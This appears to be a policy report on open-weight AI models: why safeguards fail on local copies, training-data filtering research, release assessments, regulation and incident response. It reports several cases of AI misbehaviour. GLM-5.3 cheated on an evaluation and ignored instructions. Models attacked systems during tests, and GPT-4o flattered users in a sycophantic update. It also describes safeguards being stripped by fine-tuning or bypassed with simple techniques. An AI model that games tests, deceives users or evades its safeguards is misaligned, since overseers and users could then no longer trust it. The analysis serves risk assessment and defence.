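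Account bans have no local equivalent. Even at a central provider, bans don't reliably keep people out. In the chikungunya case, the banned operator returned within days. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it restrains only people who obey it or whom the developer can find and sue. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that this condition doesn't apply to a company's internal use.

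The ratings below are judgements about local copies of open-weight models.

| Layer | What remains on a local copy | Careless user | Determined individual | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | All of it | Works | Slows them down | Little effect |
| Training to refuse | All of it, until somebody removes it | Mostly works | Fails | Fails |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Only what the owner chooses to run | Works if it is on by default | Fails | Fails |
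| Checking identity | Only the owner's own logins | Fails if the user owns the machine | Fails | Fails |
| Limiting rates | The speed of the hardware | Rarely matters | Slows large operations | Fails |
| Banning accounts | Nothing, unless the owner manages other users | Fails if the user owns the machine | Fails | Fails |

An organisation can rebuild most of these layers for its own staff. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that the organisation then has to manage access, logging and policy enforcement itself.

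### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

The choice of training data is the most durable of these defences. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this defence by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with material related to biological threats filtered out.

Their filter had two stages, because running a classifier on hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing. The first stage looked for words from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92 percent of the main training documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. The rest went to a small classifier, which separated threat-related papers from ordinary biology. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version left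 out the classifier and discarded every document that the word list flagged, or 8.4 percent of the main training data.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. To measure what they knew, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a harder format in which the model rated each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability.

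The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biology text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text also undid one of the leading earlier defences but had no effect on the filtered models. A hospital that adapts a model to its own style of notes could therefore accidentally weaken a safeguard of the earlier kind.

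O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. Someone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run many more, so they expect finding good training material to be harder. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given, including through web search. A second defence reduced that problem, but none of the defences withstood the strongest combined attack.

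Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, perhaps because writing it requires no specialised facts. Filtering is probably harder for computer security than for biology, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair ordinary software.

Other tests of filtering have had mixed results. AISI mentions work by Anthropic in which filtering also reduced harmful capabilities while keeping useful ones. OpenAI roughly halved the material in several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two results are compatible,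 because a model trained on half the papers on a subject can still learn a lot about it.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the frontier. Several large developers mention filtering, but UK AISI notes that their methods and results are not public. A buyer who wants a local model with this protection therefore has to rely on the developer's claims about it.

### How OpenAI judged an irreversible release

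A provider can repair a weak safeguard in a model it hosts centrally, but a developer that publishes weights cannot withdraw the copies, so it has to judge in advance what people might turn the model into. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether a hostile expert could modify gpt-oss until it reached the company's "High" level of danger in biology or computer security, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

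In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. To test for this, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They produced private versions of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests and were as capable in each field as they could make them.

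In biology, the strongest modified version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High". In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3 in computer security. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released the model.

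This was a much better test than counting how often the published version refuses, because it measured what an attacker could turn the model into. The comparison with other open models was also cautious in one respect, since OpenAI strengthened its own model but not its rivals', which made gpt-oss look more dangerous. But most of the tests were written questions or exercises, and a good score on those doesn't show that a novice could do the work in a laboratory.

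Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company judged its own product by an internal standard without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

### Release decisions in 2026

By summer 2026 the most capable open models were mostly Chinese, and government testers had begun to examine them quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and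 no penalty for setting off alarms.

On a second test, which measures how far a model gets in building exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, and Moonshot later published the model's weights.

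Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a larger step. The company announced it in August but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners took part in the review. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment rating GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in computer security. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models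 with their safeguards on.

High scores also need checking, because cheating can inflate them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the testing company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate tests. A model that ignores its instructions is a concern even if its score is inflated.

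Testing has become faster and more independent since 2025, but the testers can't stop a release. The assessments of GLM-5.3 were also published after the weights were released, so they could help defenders prepare but couldn't affect Z.ai's decision. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the model's built-in refusals active, so the safeguard results are only a lower limit on what a determined person could get from it.

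### The harm that one more model adds

Whether a release is dangerous depends on what people can already use. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond that:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A local model's marginal risk should be judged against the alternatives, including other open models, centrally hosted models with imperfect safeguards, search engines and paid human help. A model that could be used to do great harm may still add little risk if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers.

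Developers who apply the measure one release at a time can overlook a large cumulative increase in capability. If each new model is 5 percent more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but after ten releases capability has risen by 63 percent (1.05 to the tenth power). Özcan and colleagues make a similar point when they call OpenAI's comparison a moving target. Adding a fixed limit on absolute capability to the comparison would prevent this.

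One more open model probably adds very little to fraud. Small models that people downloaded years ago can already write fluent messages in many languages, and no one can take them back. Reaching victims and collecting the money are harder for fraudsters, and banks, phone companies and dating sites can make these steps more difficult whatever model the fraudster uses. The total harm may still be large, but a new model would add noticeably to it only if it could do something older ones could not, such as manage thousands of long deceptions without human help.

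**Cyberattack.** A single release can sharply increase the marginal risk. Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but produced no complete exploits in the government test. GLM-5.3, announced about a month after Kimi K3, could build them, if Anthropic's results are right. The added risk is greatest in the first months after a release, then falls as defenders use similar models to find and fix the flaws that the new model can find. Hospitals and small firms that are slow to install updates stay exposed longest.

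An attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) presents the case as an early warning in a joint report on Chinese open models. But DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the breaches are evidence against running models locally only if the attacker used a copy that no host could monitor or cut off.

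**Biological weapons.** A model can explain a procedure but can't supply materials, equipment or laboratory practice, so a new release probably changes the chance of a successful attack very little. Even a very small increase could matter, because one attack could kill so many people. Nobody knows the real increase, but if a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000, the expected toll would be ten more deaths a year. Society also can't fix a weakness in the human body the way a company patches its software.

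A model's willingness to answer is weak evidence about this risk. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher who asked an altered Chinese model for help in starting a pandemic and got an answer, but the answer may have been wrong or useless. CAISI's biology test has the same limitation, since it measures how readily and in how much detail a model responds but not whether the response is accurate.

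Filtering the training data makes more sense in biology than in the other two fields, because few users need the dangerous details, whereas millions of programmers need to understand software flaws. Controls outside the model may also help most in biology. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would work no matter where an attacker got advice.

### Whether to restrict the most capable open models

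The main argument for restriction is that a developer that withholds its weights can give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build complete exploits by itself, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, a comparable capability was available to anyone. Open models trail closed ones in computer security by a matter of months, and the head start ends once another developer publishes something similar.

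MacCarthy argues that governments should ban open models that fail a safety assessment. He answers the common objection that criminals would download the weights anyway by arguing that they would still need a download site or a cloud company, which governments can regulate, and that many imperfect bans are useful. Khawam (2026) likewise thinks in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work at certain chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

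How well a hosting ban would work depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1,400 GB of memory at four bits per parameter, so most attackers would have to rent servers, and a cloud company could refuse them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs about 160 GB, which fits on one large desktop Mac, so a ban on hosting it would inconvenience honest companies more than a criminal who already has a copy.

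Defenders have strong reasons to want open models. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Security staff often need to analyse malicious code, and a central model's filters may misclassify this as an attack. Fable 5's new filter already rejects some harmless programming requests. A bank may also be unwilling to send details of its security weaknesses to another company.

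Researchers need model weights to study properly how safeguards fail, because sending questions to a central service isn't enough. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models for this purpose. Downloaded weights also protect a country without a leading AI company against another cut-off like the one in June, but only for the models it already has. The House committees report that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

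Most of these benefits don't require every model to be open. A hospital writing discharge summaries or a university studying refusals can manage with a year-old model. The conflict is over the few models that substantially extend what attackers can do, because defenders want the same ability at the same time. For those models, delaying release while giving defenders early access seems better than publishing immediately or banning release permanently. Z.ai's two-week delay was a short version of this, but organisations need longer to repair their systems, although a rival's release could make a longer delay pointless.

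The argument for delay is weaker for biology, because a few months would not give people immunity to a new disease. A developer whose model gives novices real help with a biological weapon should keep the weights closed, or remove the dangerous knowledge and prove that it stays removed.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act treats open models more leniently unless they are very large. Developers of smaller open models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from other developers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The lighter treatment applies only if the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that impose special terms on large users, so Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify.

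The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. A standard estimate of training effort is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

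Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. The strictest duties therefore don't apply to many models that fit on a personal machine, though they probably apply to the largest open models. The Commission can add a smaller model to the list if its capabilities justify it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers who breach these duties, although it may struggle to collect fines from those with no business in Europe.

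The duties fall on the developer, not on someone who downloads and runs the model. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards is unlikely to take anywhere near that much.

The United States' voluntary review of AI models before release reportedly excludes open models. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials described the testing framework to AI companies at the White House. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models could face review later if they made a breakthrough.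 Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models are also exempt. These reports all rely on unnamed sources. Hess (2026) notes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House has no plans to publish the framework.

The exemption followed a campaign by Nvidia and other companies against restrictions on open models. Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among 25 signatories of a letter defending open models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory review of both open and closed models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but wrong to seek an exemption from safety testing. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently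 exempt it from the review.

His objection is sound. A review before release matters more for open weights than for a central model, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. The exemption spares small developers the cost of testing, but a capability threshold like the one for closed models would spare most of them too.

Several groups have since proposed changes. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) urges the government to make safer American open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. On 20 November, the House committees recommended building an American alternative to Chinese models and finding out which models American organisations are running. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers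 to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). None of these proposals changes the law, so an American organisation choosing an open model in December 2026 can't assume that any government examined it before release.

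## What happens to incident response

Government reviews and the developer's own tests can miss faults in a model, and some faults appear only once people use it. Responding to a fault has five stages: detecting the problem, containing the harm, correcting the cause, notifying the people affected and learning how to prevent a repeat. A central provider can carry out all five itself, but with local copies the work is split among the developer, the makers of the software that runs the model, and thousands of owners.

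### How OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released the update and withdrew it:

| Date | Event |
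|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of watching early use, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
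| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

OpenAI limited the harm with a new system prompt and corrected it by restoring the old version of the model. A prompt is only text, so OpenAI could change it in one night. Restoring the model took longer because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

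OpenAI did less well at detecting the problem. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It now suspects that several changes together caused the sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

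OpenAI also told users too little about the update. It had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and its release notes gave little detail. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch if the model behaves badly, even when the measurements look good.

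Central hosting made the reversal easy, but it let one company's mistake reach everybody within two days. A hospital with its own copy would have kept the old version until it chose to replace it.

### The same fault in thousands of local copies

Suppose OpenAI had published the sycophantic version as open weights, and 10,000 organisations had downloaded it.

| Stage | OpenAI's central service | 10,000 local copies |
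|---|---|---|
| Detect | Staff compare signals from all users over a weekend | Each owner sees only its own conversations, and the developer hears from those who complain |
| Contain | OpenAI changes one system prompt | The developer suggests a new prompt, and each owner has to add it |
| Correct | OpenAI restores the old version for everyone in about a day | The developer publishes a new file, and each owner decides whether to install it |
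| Notify | OpenAI can show every user a message | The developer has no list of owners and relies on news reports and download sites |
| Learn | OpenAI has the records, and outsiders depend on its account | Few records exist, but anyone can run the faulty version again and study it |

A published correction does nothing until somebody installs it. The owner has to hear about it, realise that it matters, find time, get permission and check that the new version works with everything else. If 80 percent of the owners who reached each of those five steps completed it, about 33 percent would install the correction (0.8 to the fifth power).

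### A memory leak in Ollama

One example is a flaw in Ollama, a free program for running models locally. Researchers at the data-security company Cyera found it and named it Bleeding Llama. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-7482 and has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

Ollama lets users create a model from a file they upload. The file includes a count of the numbers it contains, which Ollama did not check. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that an attacker could upload a small file with a count of one million. Ollama would then read past the end of the file's data into other memory, which could hold other users' conversations or passwords for other services, and save what it read as part of the new model. The attacker could then tell Ollama to send that model to another server, completing the attack in three requests without a password.

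Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama's developers on 2 February 2026. On 25 February they sent back a proposed fix, and Cyera's researchers confirmed that it worked. The next day, Cyera warned that users wouldn't know to update quickly if the developers released the fix without calling it a security patch. The release notes for the fixed version did not mention the flaw, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). Cyera then spent two months trying to get a catalogue number for the flaw, and the entry appeared on 1 May.

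For 65 days, a fix existed but most users had no reason to think it was urgent. Ollama's code is public, so an attacker could have found the flaw during that time by comparing the old version with the new one.

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet, but daily scans found far fewer. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily internet scans, which found 152,137 different addresses but only 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 the same month. Cyera doesn't explain its estimate, so the daily counts are a better guide to how many machines an attacker could reach at one time. All 16,059 had the flaw because no fix existed yet.

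Cyera also states that Ollama accepts outside connections by default. Xu and colleagues explain that this is true of the official package for Docker, a tool widely used on servers, but not of the ordinary version.

### How quickly owners update

The scans ended 12 days before the fix, so they can't show how many owners installed it, but Xu and colleagues also recorded each machine's version of Ollama, which shows what happened after five earlier flaws. Depending on the flaw, 0.43 to 2.90 percent of the machines that had an outdated version at the start had a fixed version at the same address on the last day. Another 30 to 65 percent had disappeared from the scans, and nearly all the rest were still out of date. For each flaw, 882 to 1,796 machines appeared for the first time with software older than the fix.

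After the fix for a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the overall share of machines with an outdated version fell from 61 to 41 percent, mainly because old machines went offline and new ones arrived with newer software. For the oldest of the five flaws, which let attackers run their own code, the share rose from 7.9 to 9.3 percent over the year.

If the owners of the 16,059 machines behaved like the most diligent of these groups, about 470 would install the Bleeding Llama fix and remain visible at the same address. That figure probably makes owners look worse than they are. Some machines disappeared from view because their owners closed them to the internet, which also stops outside attackers, and others may have changed address, as home connections often do. People who leave a machine open are also likely to be less careful than a hospital's IT department. Even so, thousands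 of machines stayed out of date for months after a fix was available.

Automatic updates would help, but an updater can have flaws itself. In May 2026, NewMaxx advised Windows users to install the Bleeding Llama fix but turn off Ollama's automatic updates, because the updater had unpatched flaws that could let an attacker run code.

### Flaws in the weights

Ollama's developers fixed the memory leak by making the program check the size of the data, and everything else worked as before. A model's developer can't correct a wrong drug dose that way, because no single line in the weights contains it. The developer has to train the model further and publish a new file, and the extra training may also change answers on unrelated subjects.

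Downloading a corrected model is the easiest part of replacing a faulty one. A 27-billion-parameter model at four bits takes up about 13.5 GB, which downloads in about 18 minutes on a 100-megabit connection. A hospital that tested the old model on several hundred sample cases should run them all again on the new one, and if it adapted the old model to its own style of notes, it has to repeat that work too. Other people may have published compressed or altered versions of the faulty model, and each of those needs its own correction.

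Some owners will reasonably prefer a model whose faults they know. Old models stay in use for a long time. Xu and colleagues found Llama 3, which Meta published in April 2024, on 360 of the 362 days they scanned.

Until a new model is available, owners can contain the fault with ordinary software. A hospital could compare every dose in a discharge summary with a drug database and hold back any summary with a mismatch. This works well for a fault that somebody can describe precisely, like a wrong dose, but such a check would be much harder to write for sycophancy.

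### Who can still reach local copies

No company can switch off all the local copies of a model, but several have some influence over them.

| Company | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry, such as Hugging Face or Ollama's library | Remove a faulty model, add a warning or offer a corrected version | Copies that people already have |
| Maker of the software that runs models | Change default settings, warn users or refuse to load a known faulty file | Owners who don't update, and altered files that the software doesn't recognise |
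| Maker of the operating system | Block a dangerous program or deliver a security update | Machines that stay offline, or whose owners turn the protection off |
| Chip maker | Fix or restrict the drivers that programs need to use its chips | Machines that keep the old drivers |
| Company that rents out servers | Warn a customer, block outside connections or shut down the server | Machines in homes and offices |

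The software that runs models is more centralised than the machines it runs on. Ollama and LM Studio, a similar program, both rely on llama.cpp, free software that loads a model's weights and does the calculations. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studied 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individual contributors made about 65 percent of them in the first quarters but only about 30 percent by 2026. In February 2026 the founder, Georgi Gerganov, and the core team joined Hugging Face, so the company that runs the main site for downloading open models now also employs the people who maintain much of the software for running them.

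Model developers do little of this work. Across 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each, Lee and colleagues found that the median developer had contributed none of the changes to the code for its own models. Only seven companies had contributed any, and Alibaba was not among them. If llama.cpp had a flaw in how it runs Alibaba's Qwen models, Alibaba would probably have to rely on Hugging Face's staff and volunteers to fix it.

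Lee and colleagues worry mainly about corporate power. They argue that Hugging Face increasingly decides which models are easy to find and run, and that chip makers are steering shared code towards their own products. NVIDIA, for example, made about half of the 2026 changes to a part of llama.cpp that is meant to work with any maker's graphics cards.

This concentration partly helps incident response, because one team can fix a flaw in llama.cpp and the fix can then spread to every program that uses it. The team could also make the software block a model with a dangerous fault, but the licence lets anyone publish a version without the block, so it would mostly protect people who had installed the faulty model by accident. The study counts code changes and downloads, so it can't show how many machines a fix would reach.

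Safer default settings can protect people who never read security notices, but software makers often introduce them late. LeakIX notes that MongoDB, a database program, once accepted outside connections without a password by default. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and the program's maker later changed the defaults.

Companies that rent out servers could act sooner because they have their customers' contact details. German network operators could similarly reach the owners of solar systems that needed new settings. Ten server rental companies accounted for nearly 47 percent of the observations in the year of Ollama scans.

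### What a strong update channel can break

A developer could avoid most of these delays by keeping the ability to update every copy remotely. The American security company CrowdStrike has this ability with Falcon, a program that looks for signs of an attack on customers' computers. CrowdStrike sends Falcon new detection rules automatically because attackers' methods change quickly.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty rule file. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checks such files let it through. Falcon then tried to read memory beyond the end of its data, the same kind of error as in Ollama, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected about 8.5 million computers,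 less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

Withdrawing the file did not repair those computers. They kept crashing, so CrowdStrike could not fix them over the internet, and staff had to work on each one by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on American hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34 percent) had disruptions just after the update. The researchers judged that 239 of the 1,098 failed services they examined dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring, medical images and patient records. About 58 percent of hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days.

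The study can't prove that CrowdStrike caused each of these failures, and some hospitals would have had failures on any day. But one group of connections to patient records normally had about six failures a day and had 128 on 19 July, so the update very probably caused most of the 128. Tully and colleagues could not see systems inside the hospitals or measure harm to patients.

CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not new rule files. The company has promised to give them more control over those files and to release them in stages, starting with a small group of machines. A staged release would probably have caught this fault, because crashed computers are easy to notice. If the file had gone to 1 percent of the affected machines first, it would have hit about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases are much less reliable for catching faults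 in a model's behaviour, because people may like the faulty behaviour, as the small group that first tried OpenAI's sycophantic update did.

If hospitals keep a local model for emergencies, a faulty remote update could break it in every hospital at once. An attacker who took over the update channel could do the same deliberately. Hospitals can reduce the risk from a faulty update by keeping the old software and weights on disk so that staff can switch back. Security fixes for the software should install automatically, because attackers may already be using the flaw, but in stages. A new model should wait until the hospital has tested it, unless the old one is dangerous.

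### Who has to report an incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to people's health, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that releases open weights can report only the incidents it learns about.

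Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Suppliers will have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases, and organisations that use a system will have to tell the supplier and the authorities. A hospital that builds its own dosing tool from downloaded weights may count as the supplier, and would then have to report incidents itself. But these rules don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users.

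California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

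California's definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries resulting from stolen weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Giving a patient the wrong dose because of an ordinary error would not normally qualify. The law doesn't require hospitals or private users to report incidents, though members of the public may.

Both laws therefore rely heavily on developers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice recognises that open weights are difficult to monitor after release. The Code calls for developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling users about the risks.

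### What a recall can mean for downloaded weights

A recall means stopping the use of a model people already have. A central provider can do this within hours, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available.

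A developer that recalls open weights can remove its own files, ask other sites to remove theirs and publish a warning. These steps would reduce new downloads but not affect existing copies, and Article 93 applies to developers rather than to those who hold copies.

National authorities may be able to do more in individual cases. They share enforcement of the Act with the Commission (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), and they supervise the systems that organisations build from models. An authority that knew a hospital was using a dangerous system could order the hospital to stop, but it could not order every user to stop without a list of them.

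### Who would know about an incident on a private machine

If a hospital's local model recommends a wrong dose, a pharmacist may notice and report it through the hospital's normal safety procedures. The developer will hear about it only if somebody records which model was involved and passes that information on to the developer. A person at home who follows the same bad advice and falls ill may tell a doctor about the illness without mentioning the model.

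Fraud victims see the messages but not the model that wrote them. If strangers misuse an exposed Ollama server, security teams would normally identify its owner and ask the owner or the hosting company to act. SentinelLABS points out that this often fails for machines on home connections.

In the most serious cases, police may eventually seize the computer. They could then find out which model it held, but if the software kept no log, they might never learn what anyone had asked the model to do.

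## Dividing work between central and local models

A hospital can reduce its dependence on one provider without running a model that nobody outside can monitor. It can subscribe to several providers, keep a weaker local model in reserve, share a host with other hospitals, or rent a closed model that runs in its own building. None of these options needs new control hardware, and each keeps a different part of the provider's oversight.

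### Switching between central providers

An organisation with two providers usually puts a gateway in front of them, a program that sends each request to the preferred provider and, if that provider returns an error or takes too long, to the next one on a list. LiteLLM and Portkey are examples. With a gateway, staff don't have to notice an outage and switch by hand, which took 15 minutes each time in the earlier calculation.

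A reply from the second provider is little use if its model hasn't received the earlier conversation. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, measured how often context was preserved when a conversation switched providers. They generated 150 artificial conversations. In each, the user states a fact in the first message, such as a preference for Thai food, moves on to unrelated subjects, and ends by asking the model to recall the fact. At that last question, the test software simulated a failure at OpenAI and sent the request to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The context counted as preserved if Claude's reply gave the fact correctly. The software first looked for an exact match and, if it found none, used GPT-4o to judge the reply.

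Across five runs with 750 switches, Claude recalled the fact 744 times when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation and never when it forwarded only the last message. In the six failures with the whole conversation, Claude left out a detail, such as the day in a date. A typical reply took about four and a half seconds either way.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks because Claude could only have guessed without the history, so the test's design produced the zero. Pandey and Singh present dropping the history as the industry's standard practice, but by their own account LiteLLM and Portkey resend the identical request, which in the usual format already contains the full conversation. Both researchers work for Metriqual, which sells a competing gateway. The 750 switches also come from only 150 conversations, each repeated five times. The danger is mainly to conversations that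 only the provider stores, such as those in a chatbot app, because the user may not be able to retrieve them during an outage.

While building the test, Pandey and Singh found that their early version worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time but preserved only about 28 percent of contexts with 100. This happened because the software kept all the histories in one shared store and sent Claude fragments of other people's conversations. In a hospital, that fault could put one patient's notes into another patient's summary.

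The other fault was a retry storm. They tried Google's Gemini as a fallback on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. A hundred conversations switched at once, Gemini rejected most of them, and each tried again exactly two seconds later. That comes to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit, and the gateway crashed. The standard remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay:

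wait in seconds = the smaller of 30 and (2^number of earlier retries + a random number from 0 to 1)

This stops everyone from retrying at the same moment, but it doesn't add capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests still take nearly seven minutes. The published results use only Claude as the fallback. An organisation that relies on a second provider therefore has to pay for a plan that can carry its full load, and the first provider's other customers may be switching to that provider too.

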